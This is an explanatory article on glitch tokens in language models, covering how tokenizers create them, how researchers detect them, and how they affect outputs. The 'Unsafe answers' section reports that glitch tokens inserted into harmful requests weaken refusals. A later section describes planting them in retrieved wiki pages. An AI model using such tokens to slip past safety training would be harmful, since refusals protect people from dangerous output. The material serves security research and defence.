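# Glitch tokens in language models: how they are found and how they are filtered from output before it re-enters the context

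## What is a glitch token, and how does one get into a model's vocabulary?

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model behave anomalously when it appears in the input. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, each with its own number. A model learns to handle a token by training on many examples of it. Vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and most include some that rarely appeared in the model's training data. When one of these appears in a prompt, the model may fail at something as simple as copying it.

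Rumbelow and Watkins published the first account of the problem, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, in February 2023. They found it by accident while sorting the vocabulary shared by GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, into groups of related tokens. The same few strings kept appearing nearest to the centres of these groups, with no visible connection to the group: " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint", " SolidGoldMagikarp". Web searches explained little, so they told ChatGPT to repeat the strings. It returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan".

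ChatGPT offered no control over its settings, so Rumbelow and Watkins switched to a GPT-3 model called davinci-instruct-beta and set its temperature to 0. At that setting, a model should always pick the most likely next token and so give the same answer to the same prompt. They wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string. When given one of the odd strings, the model replied that it could not hear, produced a different word, spelled out nonsense letter by letter, or insulted the user (the response to "StreamerBot" was "You're a jerk"). Some answers still changed from run to run. Rumbelow and Watkins then tested all 50,257 tokens with prompts of this kind, and the model copied the great majority correctly. They gave the few thousand suspect tokens to ChatGPT in lists of fifty, which left 374 that it could not copy. They classed about 133 of these as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely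 confused". The confused ones are often fragments of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT returned as "website".

Glitch tokens still occur in newer models, although OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023 and the models discussed above are long out of date. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, pointed to " Nameeee", which the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models sometimes mistook for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, a widely used security guide, now advises developers to keep lists of known glitch tokens and to scan a model's output for them before adding it to the model's next input.

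### Tokens, vocabularies and embeddings

A tokenizer is a program that turns text into numbers called token IDs (encoding) and turns IDs back into text (decoding). Its vocabulary is the fixed set of tokens it can produce. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", the form Reddit uses to refer to a user, as four tokens: "u" (ID 84), "/" (14), "Solid" (46933) and "GoldMagikarp" (42202). When the name follows a space instead of a slash, the whole name, including the space, is one token with the ID 43453, which is why writers on the subject keep the space inside the quotation marks. The model therefore receives the name as two numbers in the first case and one in the second, and the number 43453 does not indicate that the name contains the word "Gold".

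Each ID corresponds to one row in a table of numbers that the model learned in training. This row, called the token's input embedding, represents the token as input to the model. It has 768 numbers in the space that Rumbelow and Watkins searched. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar rows, so the rows for " cat" and " dog" should be more similar than those for " cat" and " tax".

To write a token, the model uses a second table, which holds output embeddings. At each position it computes a list of numbers, h, from everything it has read so far. It scores every token i in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of h and the token's output embedding uᵢ, so zᵢ = h · uᵢ, and then converts the scores to probabilities with pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model computes an h that has a high dot product with the output embedding of " Paris".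 Some models use the same table for reading and writing, which is called tied embeddings.

A model's context window is everything it can read at once. For a shop's customer-service assistant, that might be the shop's instructions, an order record from a database and the conversation so far, including the assistant's own replies, all as one sequence of token IDs.

A training step adjusts a token's input embedding only if the token is in the text of that step, so the row for a token that never occurs in training keeps its random starting values. Many developers also apply weight decay, which multiplies weights by a factor slightly below 1 at every step and may shrink the row towards zero. Either way, when the token appears in a prompt, the model has to compute with a row that carries no information about it.

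On the output side, training raises the probability of the token that really came next. The gradient of the loss −log p(correct token) with respect to the output embedding uᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. A token that is never the correct answer always has yᵢ = 0, so every step pushes its output embedding away from h. All absent tokens get much the same push, so their output embeddings drift in a common direction. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) uses this drift to pick out likely glitch tokens. The model also learns to give absent tokens a very low probability in any context, which would explain why it can be unable to write a string that appears in its prompt. Rumbelow and Watkins had seen a sign of this when they found many of their odd strings close to the average of all the embeddings, though they admitted that they had no good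 argument for why. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later confirmed that glitch tokens tend to cluster in the embedding space.

### How a username becomes one token

An algorithm called byte-pair encoding (BPE) added " SolidGoldMagikarp" to a vocabulary by counting how often neighbouring pieces of text occur together. Gage devised BPE in 1994 to compress data, and most current language models use some version of it. It starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit.

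Suppose a text contains only five different words: the username "zedfan" ten times, "fan" six times, "red" four times, "fat" three times and "zed" once. The starting vocabulary is the eight letters that occur. (Most real tokenizers start from single bytes and keep the space before a word, but this example uses letters and omits the spaces.) BPE counts every pair of adjacent letters within the words. The pair "f" and "a" occurs in "zedfan", "fan" and "fat" a total of 10 + 6 + 3 = 19 times, more than any other pair, so "fa" becomes a token and the counting starts again.

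| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | How "zedfan" is split afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f + a | 19 | fa | z, e, d, fa, n |
| 2 | fa + n | 16 | fan | z, e, d, fan |
| 3 | e + d | 15 | ed | z, ed, fan |
| 4 | z + ed | 11 | zed | zed, fan |
| 5 | zed + fan | 10 | zedfan | zedfan |

After five merges, the vocabulary has thirteen entries: eight letters and five merged tokens, one of which is the username. Each row of the table is a merge rule. To encode new text, a standard BPE tokenizer applies the rules in the order it learned them.

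BPE never deletes a token. The token "zed" was needed to build "zedfan", but after merge 5 it is used only in the one place where "zed" stands alone. The letters "z", "e", "d", "f", "a" and "n" no longer occur by themselves, but they all remain in the vocabulary. The count of 10 for the username applies only to the text used to build the tokenizer. If the developer then trains a model on a different collection, without the forum where zedfan was active, the token stays in the vocabulary but never appears in the training data.

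GPT-2's vocabulary contains such chains. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer Lao Mein, looks up how often their tokens occur in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. "Nitrome" (ID 42066) has a count of 8, while "TheNitrome" (42089), " TheNitromeFan" (42090), "GoldMagikarp" (42202) and " SolidGoldMagikarp" (43453) all have a count of zero. IDs follow the order of merging, so when a fragment and the longer token that contains it have adjacent IDs, the algorithm merged nothing else in between, and the fragment probably almost never occurred on its own.

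A username can become frequent enough to get its own token when its owner posts very often. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and several others were regulars of r/counting, a Reddit forum where members count upward by posting whole numbers in sequence. Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that the forum's top contributor, davidjl123, had 163,477 posts there. Part of his username, " davidjl", became token 23282, which GPT-4 misread as "jndl" or "JDL".

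### Why some entries get almost no training

The main cause of glitch tokens is a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. Developers normally build the tokenizer separately, on a smaller dataset that ideally resembles the model's training data but may not. Many instead reuse another developer's entire tokenizer.

Land and Bartolo's survey of models with public weights suggests that glitch tokens are more common when a model reuses a tokenizer built for another model. For each model, they took the 2% of the vocabulary whose embeddings looked least trained and tested those tokens with repetitive prompts that would lead a model to output almost any normal token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it even a 1% probability. GPT-NeoX 20B and its tokenizer were both trained on the Pile, and only 10 of 993 candidates were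 confirmed. OLMo v1.7, a 7-billion-parameter model, uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other data, and it had nearly 180 confirmed tokens out of 993. GPT-2 XL had 67 out of 999, while GPT-J and Phi-2, which were developed independently but use GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200 and 103. These models also differ in size and design, so the comparison is not a controlled one.

" SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed as a glitch token for GPT-J and Phi-2 but not for GPT-2. The string and its ID are the same in all three models, so whether a token is faulty depends on the model.

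Borrowing and extending a vocabulary can produce many more glitch tokens. Qwen1.5, a model family from Alibaba, extended OpenAI's "cl100k" tokenizer to over 150,000 entries. In the 32-billion-parameter version, Land and Bartolo confirmed 2,450 of 2,966 candidate glitch tokens, including archaic Chinese characters and Korean characters that are valid but never occur in normal text.

A single document is sometimes enough to add a token to the vocabulary, because BPE counts total occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from. The tokenizer data for StarCoder2, an open model for programming, are public, so Land and Bartolo could trace several strange tokens to their source. One file illustrated the maximum length of variable names in Java by repeating a run of mock Latin, and fragments of that run became tokens. Another source file, with a list of Wordle solutions by dialect, produced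 the token "Ostschwizertütsch".

Cleaning the training data after the vocabulary is fixed has the same effect as choosing different text from the start. Rumbelow and Watkins gave this as a partial explanation for the tokens they found. Many looked as if they had been scraped from the back ends of online shops, game logs and Reddit threads. A developer might remove such text from the model's training data while the entries it produced stay in the vocabulary. Small differences in text processing can have the same effect. In GPT-2, the tab and carriage-return characters appear untrained, which suggests to Land and Bartolo that the training text was normalised in a way that ordinary input is not. Yi 9B has entries such as "nConsequently", probably because someone mishandled the line-break code "\n" and left its "n" attached to the next word.

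Lao Mein doubts that filtering accounts for most glitch tokens, and favours the leftovers of merging. The two explanations seem to me less like rivals than that makes them sound, 

since they fit different tokens. No longer entry contains " TheNitromeFan", so it cannot be a leftover. If the reconstruction is any guide, the name was common in the tokenizer's text and missing from the model's. For " practition" no filtering is necessary. GPT-2's vocabulary also has " practitioner" and " practitioners", which occur 9,942 and 14,646 times in OpenWebText and absorb nearly every use of the fragment. Lao Mein found " practition" by itself only 13 times, mostly in misspellings. The misspelling "practitionerr" shows how it surfaces at all. The rule for "err" is older than the rule for " practitioner", so the tokenizer joins "err" first, which uses up the letters that the longer word needs, and " practition"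 is stranded.

In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure how common such leftovers are. For every token they compare F₁, the number of times it occurs in the finished encoding of a corpus, with F₂, the number of times longer tokens made from it occur, and compute R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂). In the toy corpus, "zed" has R = 1 / (1 + 10), about 0.09, and "fan" has R = 6 / (6 + 10), about 0.38. Their example from the Qwen tokenizer uses a cut-off of 0.25. A low ratio alone would also catch useful pieces such as the prefix "re", so they add a condition on the neighbouring tokens. Hundreds of tokens can follow "re", whereas " includ" is followed almost only by "e", "es", "ed" or "ing". By both criteria, about 10% of the entries in some widely used tokenizers are leftovers.

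Glitch tokens are not easy to remove, because longer tokens are built from them. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *GlitchPatch* that Qwen3.8-27B's tokenizer uses the glitch token "rastructure" to build the normal token "Infrastructure". If a developer deletes the merge rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer can no longer assemble "Infrastructure" and splits it into three pieces.

Some vocabulary entries are not complete characters. UTF-8, the standard way to store text, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and two to four bytes for most other characters. A tokenizer that merges bytes can therefore create a token from two of the three bytes of a Chinese character, and that token does not decode to anything by itself. Jang, Lee and colleagues, in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, call these incomplete tokens and suspect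 that they rely heavily on neighbouring tokens and are fragile next to unfamiliar ones. In addition, 13 of the 256 possible byte values never occur in valid UTF-8 text, so a tokenizer that includes every byte as a token has 13 tokens that ordinary text can never train.

Finally, a vocabulary can contain entries that the tokenizer never produces from text. If someone adds "edfan" to the toy vocabulary by hand, without a merge rule, no text will produce it, because the tokenizer always builds "fan" and "zed" first. Land and Bartolo test for this by decoding a token and encoding the result again. If they get a different ID, the token is unreachable. In Cohere's Command R models, they found over 1,400 unreachable emoji that someone had added manually. Such a token can enter a prompt only through a program that supplies raw IDs.

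### Two definitions

People define "glitch token" either by its cause or by the behaviour it produces. Land and Bartolo use the first definition, a vocabulary entry that is absent, or nearly absent, from the model's training data, though they prefer the more exact terms "under-trained" and "untrained". LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023) uses the second, defining them as tokens that cause anomalous output. Tang and colleagues test for this behaviour by asking a model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They classify a token as a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks.

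The cause-based search and the behavioural test give very different counts. Land and Bartolo typically confirm 0.1–1% of a vocabulary, excluding incomplete and unreachable tokens, while Tang and colleagues get between 11.86% and 19.50% on ten models. The cause-based search confirmed 556 tokens for Llama 3 8B. The behavioural test gives 22,026, about forty times as many, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later version with a vocabulary of the same size. A model can see a token constantly and still be unable to spell it reliably. Part of the gap comes from the length task, which is hard because the model receives numbers instead of letters. But tokens that fail only this task make up 15–29% of the behavioural set, so dropping it would still leave many thousands.

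The under-trained tokens are mostly, but not exactly, the rarest tokens in the larger set. Lao Mein found that " practition" glitches in GPT-2 while " volunte", a leftover with only 34 occurrences, does not. *Glitch Token Catalog*, by the same writer, reports that most, but not all, of the rarest tokens glitch when tested, and that most documented glitch tokens are rare.

Land and Bartolo ran their repetition test on 49,575 of OLMo v1.7's tokens as well as on the suspects, which allows a proper count. Of the 993 tokens whose embeddings looked least trained, 175 failed the test and 818 passed. Another 16 tokens outside that group also failed. We should not read these figures as error rates, because the 2% cut-off for the group is only a practical choice and many of the 818 may just be fairly rare. The figures do show that the tokens whose embeddings look least trained and the tokens that fail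 the test only partly overlap.

A well-trained token can fail the repetition test for reasons unrelated to rarity. Some models favor English so strongly that they translate a foreign word instead of copying it. In Jamba, a model from AI21, the start-of-text marker was clearly present in training, but the model never gave it a probability above about one in a hundred million in the test. Jamba had presumably learned to process the marker as input but never to generate it.

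Glitch behaviour also has no sharp boundary. In *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, Watkins and Rumbelow (2023) wrote of "degrees of glitchiness" and found it hard to decide which tokens belonged on their list. It is best to use "under-trained" for what happened in training and "glitch token" for what a given model does with the token, and to name the test that showed the behaviour.

### What lies outside the term

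Special tokens are control markers that developers define by hand, for example to mark the end of a message. They look odd in a vocabulary listing, but a model that stops at an end marker is working as intended. Developers also deliberately leave some special tokens unused and untrained so that they can add functions later without changing the tokenizer. Special tokens and glitch tokens can still overlap. StarCoder2's tokenizer has no token for the byte 0xF1 and replaces it in the input with the end-of-text marker.

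A more recent case shows how loosely people use the term. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, July 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave strange replies to a prompt that consisted of "see the below" and, on a new line, a dash. The replies read like messages from other people, and Hruss at first thought they were other users' prompts. The post explains that the input looks unfinished, so the model continues it, much as a base model would (a model trained only to continue text, not to act as an assistant). When Hruss asked the model why it had written the text, its answers consistently attributed the text to the user.

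Other people had mixed results when they tried to reproduce this. One commenter got the effect about 70% of the time; another failed in more than thirty tries on the Claude website and then succeeded through the programming interface. Some believed Anthropic had already patched it. When Hruss changed the wording to "see the math proof below", the model produced a proof, and with "story" it produced a story, so it was reading the words correctly. The exact form of the dash seemed to matter, which might suggest a token-level fault, but neither the post nor its replies identify a token that the model cannot copy or misreads as something else.

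Tang and colleagues nevertheless cite the post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. The post is poor evidence for that under either definition. Their own tests on Qwen3.8 and nine other models are much stronger evidence.

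## What does a model do when it reads a glitch token?

A model that reads a glitch token often writes a fluent answer about the wrong thing. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about Nitrome, a video game studio, and got an appropriate answer. When they removed one space from the question, so that the tokenizer encoded "TheNitrome" as a single token, the model discussed curry dishes instead.

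Tang and colleagues show a similar pair in *GlitchPatch*. The model describes an icon library when the question contains "fort awesome", but a game about building forts when it contains the glitch token "fortawesome". This error is harder to notice than an answer about curry to a question about a game studio, because a reader who did not know the library could easily believe it.

### Why the input misleads the model

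For a well-trained token like " Paris", the input row and the layers that process it hold information about what the word refers to, which words it appears with and, to some extent, how it is spelled. The model probably learns spelling indirectly, from text that hyphenates words, misspells them or lists their letters.

The model had no chance to learn any of this for a token that almost never occurred in training. Suppose weight decay has shrunk the rows of two glitch tokens, a and b, until they are almost identical, so xₐ ≈ x_b. The rest of the model is a fixed function f of its input, so in the same prompt f(xₐ) ≈ f(x_b). The model therefore tends to give both tokens the same answer, which can be a correct copy of at most one of them. If the rows have instead kept their random values, the model can tell a from b, but it has not learned which string either one stands for.

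A standard model has no way to mark an input embedding as unreadable. It must still produce a next token, and it can use the rest of the prompt to do so. It therefore writes a string when asked to repeat one, and a description when asked about a company. This would explain why so many answers have the right form but the wrong content.

A model learns to give absent tokens a low probability, but it could still copy the text correctly in smaller tokens, such as "The", "Nit" and "rome", if it knew the spelling. A wrong copy therefore suggests that the model also failed to read the token. Questions about meaning give clearer evidence of a reading failure, since a good answer about Nitrome does not have to contain the token "TheNitrome".

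Under-training is a matter of degree. For the open model OLMo v1.7, Land and Bartolo compared each token's embeddings with how often the token appeared in the first pass through the training data. They found a strong correlation across frequencies spanning ten orders of magnitude. A token seen a few dozen times may therefore have an embedding that holds some information about it. That could be why "fortawesome" led to something about forts, while "TheNitrome" led to something unrelated to its text.

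The most direct evidence that these tokens carry too little information comes from a prediction test in *GlitchPatch*. For each of ten models, Tang and colleagues took 1,000 glitch tokens and had GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, write a passage of about 200 tokens around each one. They measured how well the model being tested predicted the 32 tokens after the glitch token. They then replaced the glitch token, where possible, with normal tokens that spell the same text, and measured again on the same 32 tokens. The average prediction loss fell by 3.8%, so the normal tokens evidently gave the models information that the glitch token did not. The gain is small, probably because most of the information that helps predict the next words is elsewhere in the passage.

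### What researchers have measured inside models

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) recorded the internal values of Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model from Meta, as it read glitch tokens. They first asked it to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and found 6,425 that it could not repeat. They then ran prompts with those tokens and with an equal number of randomly chosen normal ones, and compared the model's attention weights and MLP values between the two groups. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token at a given position. The MLP is the part of each layer that transforms the information at each position separately.

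For normal tokens, the attention weights were mostly low and fairly smoothly distributed, and the MLP values, reduced to two dimensions, formed a dense cluster. For glitch tokens, both were much more scattered. Qwen-7B-Chat showed a sharper contrast in attention, where the weights lay mainly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the typical values were closer together, at about 0.5 and 0.7.

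Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap at each layer using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. In Llama 2, the gap was greatest in layers near the output, such as layers 19 to 31. They conclude that glitch tokens introduce noise that grows as it passes through the model.

The measurements fit this account but do not establish it. The last layers largely determine which token the model will write next, so measurements there should differ whenever the model is about to write a wrong word, whatever the earlier cause. The researchers also drew the normal tokens at random, without matching them to the glitch tokens by type of string, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between ordinary words and punctuation or fragments of code. The model handled some glitch tokens correctly after Zhang and colleagues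 pushed the unusual MLP values back towards the normal range, which is better evidence that those values play a causal role.

None of this explains why "TheNitrome" leads to curry in particular. Researchers have measured where the embeddings lie, how closely they track training counts and how the internal values differ, but they can still only conjecture how a poor embedding produces a specific wrong answer.

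A comparison of two models with the same vocabulary confirms that not every failure comes from under-training. Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B but only 15,878 in Llama-3.1-70B. If under-training caused every failure and the two models saw similar data, the counts should be close. They are much closer when repetition is the only test, at 11,733 and 10,049. Most of the difference therefore comes from the spelling and character-counting tests, on which the larger model does better.

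### Symptoms in older models

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* has the most detailed classification of symptoms. It covers seven models from 2022 and 2023: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13b. Newer models have long since replaced them all, so the percentages are out of date, but the kinds of failure may still be a useful guide.

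The seven models use three tokenizers, with 182,517 tokens between them. Li and colleagues gave each model the three tests that Tang and colleagues later adopted: repeating a token, spelling it and giving its length. Each prompt began with worked examples that used tokens such as "Hello". They set the temperature to 0 and ran each experiment five times. They counted a token as a glitch token after a single failure, and found 7,895. Three of the researchers then independently sorted the wrong answers into classes, compared their results and agreed on five symptoms. The percentages in the table are shares of the wrong answers on each task, given as the lowest and highest values among the seven models.

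| Symptom | Example | Share when copying | Share when spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | Llama-2-13b-chat copied the German word "wurden" as "werden" | 2–27% | 26–47% |
| Incapability | GPT-4 replied that a token made of punctuation and a line break was an empty string | 0–1% | 0–3% |
| Hallucinatory completion | GPT-3.5-turbo copied " davidjl" as "justice" | 1–16% | 3–18% |
| Question repetition | GPT-3.5-turbo answered "BundleOrNil" by repeating the prompt's lead-in to the answer and then stopping | 16–28% | 18–35% |
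| Random characters | GPT-4 copied "]!=" as "]=!=" | 30–80% | 8–47% |

The length task has no such breakdown, because Li and colleagues classed every wrong number as a hallucinatory completion. The curry answer also fits that class, but the percentages do not cover it because it came from a question about meaning.

The bizarre substitutions that made glitch tokens famous were a small part of the failures. When GPT-4 had to copy a token, fewer than 1% of its wrong answers were hallucinatory completions and 72% were random characters. This reflects the tokens it failed on. Almost half contained no letters, and another third mixed letters with other characters, as in "\GeneratedValue". Many of these look like pieces of code, and an error such as "]=!=" would break the line that contained it. Small spelling mistakes can matter too. For example, "wurden" is a past tense in German, but "werden"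 is not.

The classes also mix failures that probably have different causes. GPT-3.5-turbo spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", although it almost certainly saw many examples of such a common word in training. Li and colleagues' example of incapability is GPT-4 declining to repeat an offensive word for people with intellectual disabilities, but the model presumably could read the word and refused because of its safety training. Their definition of a glitch token excludes cases where a model objects on safety grounds, so this example should not have counted. Only GPT-4 showed any incapability, and it was a small share of the total.

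*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* also warns that glitch tokens can produce toxic text. Its only evidence is that text-davinci-003 once answered a string of mostly question marks with an obscene insult. Rumbelow and Watkins had already seen insults from a related model. Neither paper gives a rate, so we can conclude only that it happened. Some replies also ran far longer than normal, which is mainly a problem of cost.

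### Failures in practical tasks

People rarely need a model to copy or spell an isolated fragment. Tang and colleagues therefore also tested glitch tokens in tasks closer to ordinary use, on five open models. Three of these are recent (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-E4B and GLM-4.7-Flash) and two are older (Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B). For each model, they drew 2,000 tokens at random from the full set that had failed at least one of the three basic tests. Each token then appeared in three tasks:

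- **Entity questions.** The model answered a question about something whose name contains the glitch token. GPT-5.6-Terra judged whether the answer was factually relevant, and it agreed with human judges on 94% of a 50-answer sample.
- **Verbatim copying.** The model repeated a whole sentence of 15 to 25 tokens. Only an exact match counted, apart from differences in spacing.
- **Code identifiers.** The model completed a function in which the glitch token was the name of a variable or of the function itself, and had to use the name correctly.

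These are the accuracies of the original models, with no repair:

| Model | Entity questions | Verbatim copying | Code identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.9% | 36.7% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.5% | 45.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45.8% | 39.5% | 54.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36.4% | 33.3% | 45.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 45.8% | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| Mean | 43.7% | 39.5% | 52.6% |

The overall mean is 45.2%. On average, 70.7% of the sampled tokens caused a failure in at least one task, ranging from 67.4% for Llama-3.1-70B to 74.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. Newer models did not do clearly better than older ones. Qwen3.8-27B scored slightly below Llama-3.1-70B on all three tasks, but Llama has more than twice as many parameters, so the two are not directly comparable.

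The model tends to fail on the same tokens across the three tasks, as we would expect if it cannot read them. If success in each task were independent, about 0.437 × 0.395 × 0.526, or 9%, of tokens would pass all three. The actual share is 29.3%. The three accuracies also imply an average of 3 − (0.437 + 0.395 + 0.526) = 1.64 failures per token. Since only 70.7% of tokens caused any failures, those tokens must have failed an average of 1.64 / 0.707, or about 2.3, of the three tasks.

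However, tokens that fail a basic test can still work in practice. For Llama-3.1-70B, 32.6% of the sampled glitch tokens passed all three practical tasks. Some of these might count as glitch tokens only because the model miscounts their characters, but just 15% of its glitch tokens fail on length alone. So at least about a sixth of its glitch tokens fail when the model has to repeat or spell the bare string, but pass all three practical tasks. A surrounding sentence may help the model work out what the token is.

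The experiment's main weakness is that it has no matching results for normal tokens. A model may know nothing about an obscure name however the tokenizer splits it, and may make mistakes in copying any long sentence, so we can't attribute the whole shortfall from 100% to glitch tokens. Mean accuracy rose by 22.6 percentage points, to 67.8%, when Tang and colleagues replaced the glitch tokens they could with normal tokens that spell the same text. That increase is a rough lower limit on the share of failures that depended on how the tokenizer encoded a single string.

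### Unsafe answers

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and glitch tokens seem to weaken those refusals. For the *GlitchPatch* paper, Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and put a randomly chosen glitch token in each request. GPT-5.6-Terra judged the answers and agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100. It rated 30.9% of Mistral-7B's answers unsafe, 22.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's and 17.3% of Llama-3.1-70B's, an average of 23.4%.

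The paper gives no rate for the same requests without a glitch token. This is a serious gap because a model may comply with some harmful requests anyway, so the 23.4% figure does not show how many unsafe answers the glitch tokens added. In the repair experiment, the researchers replaced the glitch tokens with normal tokens without changing the wording of the requests, and the average fell to 6.1%. That drop of about 17 points is hard to explain unless the glitch tokens contributed. But the repaired requests are only a partial substitute for a baseline, because some tokens had no replacement and an unusual way of splitting a word might itself affect whether a model refuses.

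Tang, Qi and colleagues had already reported a much higher figure in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (USENIX Security conference, August 2026). The average rate of unsafe behaviour was 96.36% before repair and 2.87% after. They also found that glitch tokens caused safety failures across model families and tokenizers, in commercial models and in moderation systems (programs that screen text for harmful content). They reported the problem to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

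*GlitchPatch* says that it follows the earlier paper's method and reproduces its findings, but its figure of 23.4% is far below the earlier paper's 96.36%, so it can have reproduced only the general effect. *GlitchPatch* chose its tokens at random, so 23.4% describes a typical glitch token. The higher figure may describe tokens or prompts that an attacker would select because they work. It is probably more relevant to deliberate misuse, and the lower figure to accidental exposure. The two papers share several authors, including both lead authors, so *GlitchPatch* is not an independent replication.

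The usual explanation is that safety training works by example. Land and Bartolo suggest that an under-trained token may push a model outside the range of inputs it was trained on, where its refusals are less reliable. This is plausible for one model but does not easily explain why the effect transfers between tokenizers. A string that is a single glitch token in one model will often be several tokens in another, and those tokens may all be well trained. If the string still weakens refusals there, an under-trained embedding cannot be the only cause. Strange text may be enough to disrupt some refusals, even when it is not a glitch token for the model reading it.

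There is less evidence on how glitch tokens affect instruction following more generally. *GlitchPatch* cites earlier work for the claim that they degrade it, but does not report its own rate for this. The closest measurement is of question-repetition errors in the older models, where the model echoed part of the prompt or asked for clarification instead of doing the task. These errors made up 16–28% of the wrong answers on the copying task.

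### How often users meet these failures

Two counts of how often glitch tokens occur give conflicting results. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* looked for them in three public datasets, including two collections of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through ShareGPT. In the larger collection, an average of 2.22% of all tokens were glitch tokens. If they were spread at random, a 100-token message would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.9778¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one.

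Tang and colleagues found few glitch tokens in standard test questions. They ran 3,164 questions from four benchmarks on ten models, and only 595 of the 31,640 question-model pairs (1.9%) contained a glitch token. The share was 0.6% for school mathematics problems and 7.6% for programming problems.

The two studies used similar tests, so the difference probably comes from which tokens failed them. Vicuna-13b, for example, misspelled the token "doesn" as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n". If the tokenizer produces that token whenever someone writes "doesn't", every "doesn't" adds to the count, even though the model presumably has no trouble with the word in a sentence. A few common tokens like this could account for most of the 2.22%, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the model makes mistakes.

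The benchmark experiment comes closer to measuring harm. Tang and colleagues had a replacement for the glitch token in 489 of the 595 cases, so they could compare the answers with and without the replacement. It corrected five answers, made two correct answers wrong, and did not affect whether the other 482 were correct. The seven changes, none of them in a programming problem, amount to about one in 4,500 of the 31,640 cases.

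A further test suggests why the effect was so small. The researchers put glitch tokens into sentences of 40 to 60 tokens and asked questions that depended only on the normal words nearby. Three models answered 87–92% correctly with the glitch tokens in place, and replacing the tokens changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points. A glitch token apparently does little to disrupt how the model reads the text around it, so users will usually notice nothing if the answer does not depend on the token.

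Benchmark questions are an easy case, though, because many are multiple-choice, few require the model to reproduce a rare name exactly, and they contain little of the material that glitch tokens tend to come from, such as usernames, web-page code and spam. A shopping chatbot that repeats product names from a database, or a programming tool that works with unusual identifiers, would have to handle such strings more often. Land and Bartolo note that the risk grows as models use tools and retrieve outside data, because the user may never see the text that causes the failure. Nobody seems to have published a failure rate for such systems, and even a reliable rate would cover only accidental failures, since an attacker can choose which token to insert.

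## Can a glitch token exhaust computing time or money?

OWASP, the nonprofit foundation behind the Top 10 for LLM applications, treats glitch tokens as a resource problem. Its advice appears in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry about applications that let people use a model excessively. Such use can make a service unavailable, run up the owner's bill or allow a competitor to copy the model from its answers.

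The entry covers glitch token filtering in one sentence, as number 12 of its 15 countermeasures. It recommends that developers "build lists of known glitch tokens" and then "scan output before adding it to the model's context window".

The rest of the entry doesn't explain how a glitch token would consume resources or why checking the output would help. None of the seven vulnerabilities and six attack scenarios it describes involves a glitch token. They include very large inputs, floods of requests and queries that take a lot of computation to answer. None of the titles of its ten references mentions glitch tokens, although one reference is about "sponge examples", inputs that an attacker designs to waste energy and time.

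### Where the advice came from

The sentence originally referred to an attack on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG application searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and puts them in the prompt. Markus Hupfauer (username mhupfauer) asked the project to cover the attack in *Extend LLM-04*, a post of 10 April 2024 on OWASP's public issue tracker. He was concerned that someone could add glitch tokens to, say, a page on a company's internal wiki, and that the application would then pass them to the model whenever an employee asked about that topic.

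An OWASP collaborator accepted four additions to the draft: a descriptive paragraph, an example of the vulnerability, an attack scenario and a countermeasure. The countermeasure was for developers to scan "RAG output", meaning the documents that the search step retrieves and gives to the model as input.

The published entry omits the word "RAG" and the other three additions, so "output" now seems to mean the model's own output. OWASP (2024) dated the finished edition 18 November, seven months after the proposal. An editor may have wanted the advice to cover more than retrieved documents, but it seems at least as likely that the sentence lost its context in a reorganisation. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI applications, the 2025 edition turned the older denial-of-service entry into "Unbounded Consumption" and merged the model theft entry into it.

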